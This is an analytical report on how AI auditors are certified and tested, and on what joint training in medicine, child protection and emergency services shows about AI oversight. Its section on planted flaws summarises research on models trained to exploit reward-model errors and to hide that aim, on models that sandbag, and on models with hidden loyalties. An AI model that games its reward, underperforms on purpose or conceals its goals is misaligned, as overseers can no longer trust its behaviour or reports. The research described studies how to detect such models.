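Certification bodies must stay independent of their clients, so they may not advise a client on AI, security or risk management, or do its internal audits. Their staff may teach public courses, but only with generic material that anyone can obtain. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the client to label its products as certified. A job applicant who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on the ranking company's website could easily assume that its product is certified.

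The standard is less strict about how deeply auditors must know a subject. In many areas the certification body decides this, so two bodies can both comply while one expects far more than the other. Each body must also show that its methods for evaluating auditors are effective, a requirement from the older general standard for certification bodies. Usually, a competent evaluator watches the auditor conduct an audit and can see whether she asks sensible questions and follows up weak answers. But if both overlook a fault in the client's procedures, the evaluator will record a good performance.

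ISO/IEC 42006 covers only this one kind of audit. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, warns in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits. Satisfying every item above does not show that an auditor can test ranking software for bias, let alone examine a frontier model.

### An examination for individuals

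ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and lasts two and a half hours. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides it into AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), and auditing tools and techniques (21%). The auditing part therefore has about 19 questions, which cover how to plan an audit, draw samples, collect evidence and report results. The operations part also covers ways of testing AI systems.

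Candidates must already hold ISACA's own certification for information systems auditors, or one of several accountancy and internal audit qualifications if their job involves auditing or advising on IT. So the credential is designed for auditors who want to learn about AI. A data scientist who has spent ten years testing models can't take the exam without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant. After passing, candidates pay ISACA a $50 application fee and agree to a code of ethics, but they don't have to audit an AI system at any stage.

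ISACA lists 23 further tasks as "other skills tested", and 21 of them start with "evaluate". One is to evaluate whether the data that goes into a model is appropriate or biased. A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows that a hiring model trained on past recruits may reproduce past discrimination. But auditors have to find such problems without a list of possible answers, and it's hard to test that with multiple choice. For example, a candidate might have to notice that one of 40 columns in a real dataset, "years since last job", penalises women who took time off to raise children.

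No published study appears to have tested whether people with this or any other AI audit credential find more faults in real audits than people without one. The credential still has some value, since someone who can't answer basic questions about data governance probably shouldn't audit it. But it is an assumption that people who can answer the questions can also find the faults. When researchers compared scores on AI literacy tests with people's ratings of their own literacy, the scores and ratings barely agreed, so it would be unwise to assume that an exam measures the same thing as performance in an audit.

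### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government's roadmap says that existing certifications for AI assurance are hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues any of them. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. It also found that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

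The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals, but a group of organisations would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

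That group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, began work in June 2026 for an initial period of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, among the members. BCS has an interest in the outcome because it runs certifications and had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals. The trade association techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) confirms that Britain still had no agreed competency framework when the consortium started.

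The framework is supposed to describe good work in different roles. The consortium's announced tasks do not include measuring whether people who meet its standards find more faults. Adding such a check now would be easier than adding it once thousands of people hold a certificate and would object to losing it.

### Whether to certify people now

Supporters of early certification want a minimum standard that keeps out the worst providers. According to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*, BSI has complained that qualified auditors are scarce and that there are "hundreds" of British assurance firms, many of which also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells standards, but its point about independence is sound.

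The sellers of credentials also compete with each other. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) predict in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that this competition will push sellers towards cheaper and quicker courses, and they want governments to set minimum standards for training and credentials. There are signs that they are right about speed. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a marketing brochure from a company that sells certificates, advertises five steps to becoming a recognised auditor, each "achievable in weeks, not years". Someone who followed it would still fall far short of the experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, but a client who has never heard of that standard may not realise this.

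The argument for waiting is that a certificate can only show that someone knows the methods, and many of the methods are unsettled. The UK government thinks that setting up a regulated industry body immediately "may be premature". It also cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An exam based on those measures would give official approval to bad practice. Faveri and colleagues themselves say that nobody has agreed what an AI audit should examine or what score would count as a pass, and that efforts to train auditors depend on settling this.

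The two sides of the debate over certifying AI auditors are partly talking about different skills. Financial auditors settled long ago how to draw a sample, document evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, and certifiers can already test these skills. Bias testers have accepted calculations but don't agree on how large a difference between groups is too large. For frontier models, even specialists disagree about which techniques work. It seems sensible to certify the settled skills for all three jobs, and to make any certificate for frontier work expire soon and require a practical test. A single title of "certified AI auditor" would be the worst choice, because people would trust the unsettled skills on the strength of the settled ones.

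### New York City's bias audits

New York City made bias audits compulsory before AI auditing had become a profession. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

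The auditor has to calculate *impact ratios* by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratio is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. In an invented example, a tool screens 400 applicants, with only two racial groups to keep the table short:

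| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 62 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 52 | 26% | 0.84 |
| White | 200 | 62 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 52 | 26% | 0.84 |
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.94 |
| White women | 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.63 |

A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as a warning sign. Here the ratios for women (52 ÷ 62, since the groups are the same size) and for Black applicants both pass. The tool's problem is with Black women, and it appears only when the auditor looks at sex and race together.

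This arithmetic takes only a spreadsheet, but knowing what the numbers can support is harder. The 12-point gap between Black women and the most-selected groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could just about be due to chance, and an auditor should ask for more data before reassuring or alarming anyone. If a third of applicants did not state their race, she should ask whether those who did are typical of all applicants. The ratios also can't show whether the tool picks good employees, because a tool that chose people at random would get nearly perfect ratios.

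The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgment who has no part in making or using the tool and no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The rules don't require a degree, experience or a certificate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.63 and keep using the tool, although the employer might then face a discrimination claim.

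### How well the city spotted violations

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law over the two years to June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP's review found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. If all 17 were real, DCWP caught about 6% of them. The Comptroller's staff may have been too suspicious, and one company may account for several instances, but nearly all of the staff's findings would have to be wrong for DCWP's result to look good.

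The department also depended on the public to report violations, but it received only two complaints. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the hotline, and only three were routed correctly. These calls worked like seeded errors, because the staff knew where each one should have gone. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%), but they are enough to show that the hotline was unreliable.

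Better-trained inspectors would have caught some of the violations, and operators could learn in a few minutes where to send a call, but other violations leave nothing to inspect. The Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies in effect decide for themselves whether their tools do. A website with no audit could therefore belong to an employer that is breaking the law or to one that the law doesn't cover. To find out which, an inspector has to ask what software the employer uses and have the power to require an answer.

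RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the audit made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP accepted most of them. But the Comptroller audited the department, not the private firms that calculate the ratios. The city has required bias audits for three years and still has not found out how good the bias auditors are.

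### A model with a planted objective

To test auditors, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators trained a language model to pursue an unwanted aim, then asked teams who knew nothing about its training to work out what was wrong with it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025).

The aim concerned *reward models*, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot can learn to get high scores instead of helping the user. The researchers invented a list of such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. They trained their chatbot on documents that described these supposed mistakes,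 and then trained it to exploit most of them. It went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, and not just a set of odd habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden aim. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

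The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and provoked the model into odd behaviour. They also used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, such as a part that becomes active when the text concerns reward models. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the model's flaw compared eight techniques. One simple technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it disclosed information more readily in that role.

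The exercise is weak evidence that auditors need full access, although the claim is plausible and the exercise is often taken as proof of it. Only one of the four teams lacked full access. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without it. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The task was easier than a real audit because the training data contained documents describing the reward model's supposed mistakes. A team that searched the data well could find text that came close to stating the flaw outright. If a model developed an unwanted aim by accident, its training data would probably contain no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas most real auditors have to look for a fault that may not exist.

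Even so, the exercise tested whether auditors reached the right answer, which none of the credentials described above does. The researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so they could tell which teams were right. When an ordinary auditor reports that a system is sound, nobody can tell whether she is right or has missed a fault, and the client may prefer not to know. The Comptroller's review of DCWP could only compare one opinion with another.

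### Later exercises

The March exercise used one flawed model and no sound ones, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their collaborators, used both kinds. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could (*sandbagging*), and another team tried to identify which ones.

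The second team could not do so reliably. Further training on the task brought out abilities that sandbagging models had concealed, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore have wrongly accused some honest models. Without honest models, the exercise would have made the technique look better than it is.

In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent investigated the model from the March exercise without human help. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of single runs, and a system that combined the findings of many runs found it 42% of the time. The human teams with access did better, but their three successes are too few for a precise comparison.

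*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of test cases: 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour does not reveal it. The researchers used an AI agent to compare auditing tools and found that some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent find more. The same could easily happen with people. A course might teach an auditor to operate an excellent tool without making her better at deciding what to investigate with it, and only a test of the auditor would reveal this.

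### Scoring auditors with known flaws

A certifier could use such models to test people. Candidates would investigate a mixture of flawed and sound models, and the certifier would record both the flaws they caught and the sound models they wrongly called flawed. Time is the main obstacle. If each model took three days, as in the March exercise, a test with ten models would take 30 working days and still give only a rough idea of how often a candidate catches flaws. This helps explain why credentials rely on multiple-choice questions. Shorter tasks would help, and certifiers could assess whole teams, since auditors rarely work alone.

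Auditors in the other two jobs are cheaper to test. For management system auditors, a certifier could write records for a fictional company that include, for example, a discrimination complaint nobody followed up and a risk assessment that predates the system it describes. For bias auditors, it could supply hiring data with a known error, such as a missing batch of rejected applicants, and see who notices before calculating the ratios. ISO/IEC 42006 would allow a certification body to do this because it doesn't prescribe which evaluation methods to use.

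The same tests could show whether existing credentials predict how well people audit. ISACA could invite people who had taken its examination to audit the fictional company, and see whether those with higher marks found more of the faults. It would have to include people who failed, because the marks of those who passed would be so similar that even a good examination might seem to predict nothing.

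A lasting weakness of planted flaws is that auditors may learn to find only the kinds that certifiers plant. In the Berlin spacecraft experiment, students who practised with a silent alarm became better at noticing silent alarms but no better at noticing wrong diagnoses. Certifiers would therefore have to keep changing the flaws and, where possible, copy them from faults found in real systems.

### New demand in 2026

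Demand for AI auditors is growing faster than the means of testing them. Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors both increased that demand in 2026. A registry helps clients find auditors and makes it easier to trace those who do bad work. Being listed is evidence of skill only if auditors have to demonstrate skill to get on the registry, and the profession doesn't yet have an accepted test.

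In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators will do the least settled of the three jobs, and neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor ISACA's examination prepares them much for it. Their access may matter as much as how laboratories choose them, since the only team to fail in March 2025 was the one that could not look inside the model. A laboratory could check whether both are adequate by giving its evaluators a model with a planted flaw, under the same conditions as their real work, before anyone relies on their reports.

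## Joint training and joint protocols in medicine, child protection and emergencies

An auditor or overseer who finds a fault in an AI system has to tell someone who can fix it, and that person often has a different profession or employer. The two might communicate better if they had trained together, but nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of joint and separate training in AI oversight.

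Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026) argue in *The AI Colleague* that teaching AI literacy to individual clinicians is not enough, because AI changes how a whole clinical team communicates and who is accountable. They make a case for joint training but do not test it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that rely on public information, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible practice in its field. Hospitals, child protection agencies and emergency services have much longer experience of training together, so most of the evidence has to come from them.

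### A trial with four groups

Suppose 80 hospitals in a health service use the same AI system to read scans. Radiologists notice when the system misses a tumour, while IT staff know when the supplier has changed the software. Somebody has to combine these facts to discover that an update is causing the misses.

The health service could randomly assign 20 hospitals to each of four groups. The course would cover the same material in the same number of hours everywhere, but radiologists and IT staff would take it together in half of the hospitals and separately in the other half. Within each half, 20 hospitals would also adopt a one-page protocol. It might say that a radiologist who sees two similar misses in a week must tell a named person in IT, who must check for recent changes and reply within a day.

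Evaluators would then plant faults and count how many reach someone who can suspend the system. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No joint protocol | Joint protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Separate courses | 40% | 60% |
| Joint course | 50% | 64% |

Each difference between neighbouring cells answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
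| Joint against separate courses, no protocol | +10 points | What learning together adds when nobody has agreed who does what |
| Joint against separate courses, with protocol | +4 points | What learning together adds when a procedure already exists |
| Protocol against none, after separate courses | +20 points | What a procedure does for people who have never trained together |
| Protocol against none, after a joint course | +14 points | Whether people who have trained together still need a written procedure |

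In this example, a hospital that already had a protocol would gain only 4 points from a joint course, which might not justify closing two departments for a day. The effects of the course and the protocol partly overlap, since together they add 24 points rather than the 30 obtained by summing their separate effects. They could instead reinforce each other. If the last cell were 85%, joint teaching would add 25 points in hospitals with a protocol, perhaps because people follow a procedure better once they have practised it with staff from the other department.

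The health service would have to randomise whole hospitals, because a protocol can't apply to half a radiology department. That makes the trial expensive, since its precision depends much more on the number of hospitals than on the number of staff. Detecting whether the course and the protocol reinforce each other takes about four times as many hospitals as detecting an average effect of the same size.

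No study in medicine, child protection or emergency response has included groups from all four cells. Most studies compare people in one cell with people who had no training.

### Doctors and nurses who learn together

Health researchers use the term *interprofessional education* for courses in which members of different professions learn interactively with each other to work together better or improve patients' health. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has examined the evidence several times. Its *Training health and social care professionals to work together effectively* (2013) covers 15 studies, eight of them randomised trials. It includes only studies that measured patients' outcomes or how staff delivered care, not those that measured only attitudes or knowledge.

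Seven of the studies had positive results, four had both positive and neutral results, and four found no effect. The positive results included fewer clinical errors in emergency departments and better management of domestic violence cases. The courses and outcomes varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so the count does not show how large the benefits were.

None of the 15 studies compared joint training with separate training. Each compared staff who took a joint course with staff who got no such course, or with the same staff before they took it. A positive result may therefore mean only that a course on emergency care improves emergency care, whether staff take it jointly or separately.

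*Interprofessional education* (2001), the first version of the review, set out to compare joint learning with separate learning. *Measuring changes in perception* reports that the review found no eligible studies in 2001, six in 2008 and 15 in the latest version. The later versions also accepted studies that compared joint learning with no training, and all 15 are of that kind. Twelve years after the first version, the review had still found no studies comparing joint learning with separate learning.

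A few researchers have since compared joint and separate training directly. *Comparison of learning outcomes of interprofessional education simulation with traditional single-profession education* describes a four-week simulation course for 18 medical and 36 nursing students. Half trained jointly first and then separately, and the others did the reverse. Midway through, when each group had experienced only one kind of training, both had made moderate to large gains on several measures. An evaluator who had looked only at the joint group might have credited its gains to learning together. Because all the students eventually did both kinds of training, the study can't show which has the more lasting effect.

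*Interprofessional versus monoprofessional case-based learning in childhood cancer* describes a planned randomised trial with qualified staff. The trial makes the right comparison, but its main outcome is a questionnaire in which participants rate their own team's collaboration. People who have just spent a day with colleagues from other professions may well give higher ratings, whether or not they work differently afterwards.

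Evidence on how joint training affects patients is scarce. *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* summarises a later review of joint training, in which 25 studies reported learners' reactions, 19 knowledge and skills, 13 changes in organisations, and 10 patients' outcomes. None had a negative result. Selective publication may partly explain this, because even a harmless course should occasionally be followed by worse results by chance.

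Cochrane has separately reviewed joint working practices, such as shared ward rounds, meetings and checklists, which are closer to a protocol than to a course. According to *Interprofessional collaborative practice in health and social care*, that review covered nine randomised trials and found that these practices may improve care, but rated the evidence as low quality.

All this applies only loosely to AI oversight. Doctors and nurses who take a course together usually return to the same ward and use what they learned on the same patients. People who oversee AI may not work together at all. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), an interview study, found that public bodies frequently separate technical oversight from oversight by people who know the subject. A joint course might teach these groups more, because each knows so little about the other's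 work, but they would have fewer chances to practise what they learned.

### Team training in American veterans' hospitals

The best-known evidence that team training saves lives comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. It began a national training programme for surgical teams in 2006. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks, as airline crews do, and to hold checklist-guided briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. Coaches interviewed each team by telephone four times over the following year.

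Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had joined the programme with 34 that had not yet done so:

| | Trained (74 hospitals) | Not yet trained (34 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Change in death rate (95% confidence interval) | −18% (−24% to −9%) | −7% (−20% to +6%) |

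The death rates are adjusted for the severity of patients' illness and the complexity of their operations. Both groups ended at 14, so the trained hospitals improved more only because they started with a higher death rate. If they had started from a bad year, their rate would probably have fallen without training. A rough calculation from the published intervals also suggests that the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

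Neily and colleagues accounted for the unequal start by comparing hospitals that had been similar beforehand, including in their death rates. In that analysis the decline was about 1.5 times as great in the trained hospitals as in the untrained ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.07), compared with about 2.5 times in the raw figures. They also found that the death rate fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 for every quarter a hospital spent in the programme, as one would expect if the training worked.

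Some doubt remains because the hospitals weren't randomly assigned. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready for training may be improving anyway. The control group also covers only the change from 2006 to 2007, while 32 of the trained hospitals joined in 2008. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, reported that surgical complications also fell, but they used data from the same study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

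Even if the programme did save lives, the study can't show which part of it was responsible, because the trained hospitals got a joint course, a checklist and a year of coaching, and the others got none. This would be like comparing the group that got the joint course and protocol in the four-group trial with a hospital outside the trial. Neily and colleagues suspect that the briefings mattered most. Teams told them about discovering during briefings that a patient was taking blood thinners or needed a heart check before surgery.

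An organisation that uses AI could copy the briefing. Before a benefits office starts on the day's cases, a caseworker, a data analyst and a supervisor could spend five minutes on what has changed in the model, which errors were found yesterday and who can suspend the system. But a briefing only brings out problems that someone in the room already knows about or can easily look up. A nurse can see that an implant is missing from the shelf, whereas a wrong AI recommendation may look exactly like a right one. For this reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends teaching users to distinguish fluent output from correct output. The office would also find it harder than the veterans' hospitals did to learn whether its briefings worked, because the hospitals already counted deaths within 30 days of an operation, while few offices keep a reliable count of their AI system's errors.

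### The surgical checklist in Ontario

Surgical checklists also show what may happen when a protocol spreads faster than the training for it. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items for the team to go through around an operation. A 2009 study reported that after eight hospitals adopted it, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes in those hospitals could have contributed. Nearly 6,000 hospitals were soon using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

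In 2010, Ontario began publishing each hospital's use of surgical safety checklists, which gave hospitals a strong reason to adopt one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations before checklists were introduced with about 106,000 afterward, in 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

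Ontario did not require formal team training. All but four hospitals used some special intervention or educational programme, but these could have ranged from a full course to a short talk. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits had either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that followed patients from admission to discharge.

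These figures don't establish that a protocol works with joint training and fails without it. In Ontario the odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That interval excludes the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009 but just includes the 18% fall in the veterans' hospitals that received training. Ontario's patients were also very different, since most of the operations there did not involve a hospital stay and a fifth were on eyes.

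Another explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the patient safety expert Lucian Leape doubted this. A Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Patients there whose checklist was complete had much lower odds of dying than patients before its introduction, but the other patients did not. However, teams may skip items in an emergency, when patients are more likely to die anyway, and Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the difference.

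Critics of the Ontario study made a similar point. One told Global News that culture does not change "if you do it as a tick-box exercise". This may be right, but it is hard to disprove, because anyone can blame a failed checklist on the people who used it. Urbach expected checklists to stay, and hoped his results would be a "reality check" for people who expect large improvements from simple measures.

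Box-ticking is probably a bigger danger in AI oversight than in surgery, because a surgeon can hear whether the nurse reads the items aloud, while an overseer can confirm an AI recommendation with one click, without checking it, and leave a perfect record. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to report how reliably people and AI agents work together, warns that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. The Dutch figures are also a warning for evaluators, because if an office finds fewer errors in cases where staff completed every check, those cases may have been easy ones.

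A protocol for AI also needs to be revised more often. The items a surgical team has to confirm, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, hardly change over decades, but a list of an AI system's known weaknesses may be wrong after the next update. Staff who have memorized the old list will then keep checking for errors the system no longer makes.

### Child protection courses in England

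In child protection, each agency may hold only part of the evidence. A teacher notices that a child is often absent, a doctor treats an injury, and a police officer attends a domestic dispute at the same address. After the 1974 inquiry into the death of Maria Colwell, English agencies set up local committees that offered joint training. Local Safeguarding Children Boards later took over this work as part of the government's response to the inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death.

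Carpenter, Hackett and colleagues (2010) observe in *Outcomes of Interagency Training to Safeguard Children* that the government's guidance called joint training "highly effective" but offered no evidence. They evaluated 139 courses run by eight boards, with nearly 1,500 participants. Most courses lasted one day and cost about £100 per person.

In one typical exercise, participants read case studies and rated their worry about each child out of ten. They then compared scores with people from other agencies and explained their reasons. In another, they marked on a flow chart of a child protection case where their own agency became involved. The trainers also went through the agreed rules for sharing information. Participants were learning a joint protocol together, so the study can't separate the course's effect from the protocol's.

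Participants answered the same questions at registration, at the start and end of the course, and three months later. Scores did not change significantly between registration and the start, so neither the passage of time nor practice with the questionnaire explains the later improvement. By the end of the course, participants had improved by amounts that Carpenter and colleagues class as "large" or "very large". The pattern was the same in all eight areas, and people whose employers had made them attend also improved.

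This is a stronger design than a feedback form, but many of the gains were self-reported, such as confidence in working with other professions and understanding of what those professions do. Staff who took a half-day course on matching faces also believed they had improved, but tests showed they had not. On some topics, such as research on how a parent's mental illness affects children, participants in the safeguarding courses showed little or no gain in assessed knowledge.

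The gains were still there after three months, but Carpenter and colleagues call the response rate disappointing. If the people who found the course most useful were also the most likely to reply, the average would stay high even if others had forgotten what they learned. The main outcomes they report do not include children's safety. One trainer thought the course could raise awareness of procedures, but was "not sure exactly how it would benefit service users".

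The study had no group that trained separately, although one might not have been hard to find. Large agencies such as health and education already ran their own safeguarding courses, which Carpenter and colleagues noticed overlapped considerably with the joint ones. A board could have used a lottery to offer each person a place on one type of course or the other, and later tested everyone on the same case files.

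CYP Now reported that the researchers found the small number of doctors on the courses "alarming". A joint course can't improve cooperation with people who don't attend it. AI training could easily have the same problem, because the engineers who understand a system may work for a supplier that has no duty to send them.

The scoring exercise would work for AI oversight with little change. A trainer could give a caseworker, a data analyst and an equality inspector the same file on a fraud model and ask each to score how worried they are. If the analyst scores it two because the overall error rate is low, and the inspector scores it eight because most of the errors affect one nationality, both will learn something a lecture might not have taught them.

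But courses on overseeing AI would need updating much more often than safeguarding courses. Carpenter and colleagues already worried that the research findings taught on these courses go out of date quickly. The signs of neglect that a teacher learned in 2010 still apply, but learning the typical mistakes of a 2024 chatbot may not prepare someone well to oversee its successor. AI errors also tend to leave fewer traces. A teacher who sees a child every day has many chances to notice that something is wrong, while someone whose claim a model wrongly rejects may never learn that a model was involved.

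### The emergency services at Manchester Arena

British police, fire and ambulance services share a doctrine, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). It grew out of recommendations made at the inquest into the London bombings of 7 July 2005. Commanders from the three services are supposed to meet near the scene, or at least stay in effective contact, so that they can agree on the risks and coordinate the rescue.

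On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena. The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry's report (2022) covers the emergency response. The inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders, concluded that JESIP had failed, and not for the first time, according to The Conversation. IFSEC Global reports that the commanders did not gather in one place or communicate effectively, and that only one paramedic was present in the first 44 minutes. The services did not quickly agree on a rendezvous point, and the fire service sent engines to a station three miles away while it waited for more information, according to Security Middle East's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry*.

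The doctrine therefore existed but had almost no effect when it was needed, partly because training had been patchy. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* lists the findings that Greater Manchester Police had not adequately embedded JESIP among its staff and had not taught its unarmed officers about Operation Plato, the national plan for an attack by armed terrorists on the move. According to Professional Security, Saunders said that some people in command had not had enough instruction or training.

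But the services had also trained together. The inquiry's lawyer said the police force had played a prominent part in exercises before the attack, according to The Independent's report of a hearing. ASIS's *Manchester Inquiry* reports that many of the failures that night, most clearly the almost complete failure of JESIP, had already occurred in exercises or real emergencies. The force duty officer takes charge of the police response in its first minutes. The inquiry found that by 2017 the force knew a major attack could overwhelm this officer, but had not done enough about it. The chief constable, Stephen Watson, admitted that the force had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises, according to Police Professional's *Counter terror head ‘determined’ inquiry findings help shape response to terrorism*.

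At least some of the exercises had therefore worked as tests, because they exposed a weakness that later proved serious. Managers did not fix it, and more joint training of the same kind would probably have exposed it again.

One disaster can show that having a protocol and holding joint exercises are not enough to make people follow the protocol under pressure. It can't show that JESIP is useless, because inquiries examine responses that went badly, not those that went to plan. It also can't show how the services would have done without JESIP, or with JESIP and thorough training.

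Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service accepted that there had been "a complete failure in multi-agency working". It has since put all its officers from station manager upwards through JESIP courses designed with the other local services, and says eight multi-agency exercises took place in early 2019. It describes itself as better trained and prepared, and says it has tested the changes in many major incidents. This is the service's own assessment, but real incidents are a harder test than most courses face.

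The overloaded duty officer is the part of the story that applies most directly to AI. Many organisations will be inclined to write protocols that send every concern about an AI system to one person, which works while reports arrive one at a time. If a faulty update goes live on a Monday morning, the same error may appear in hundreds of offices at once, and by noon the person responsible for suspending the system may have 400 unread messages. An organisation could test for this by sending a few hundred invented reports in an hour and timing how long it takes someone to stop the system.

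Unlike a bombing, a model that begins to reject honest claimants doesn't make it obvious that staff should start following the protocol. The protocol therefore needs defined triggers, such as a set rise in successful appeals or two similar errors in a week. Training for AI oversight also has to be faster. The fire service took from October 2018 to June 2021 to train all those officers. JESIP's principles stayed the same throughout, but an organisation that took as long to teach its staff about an AI model might replace the model before the last of them finished.
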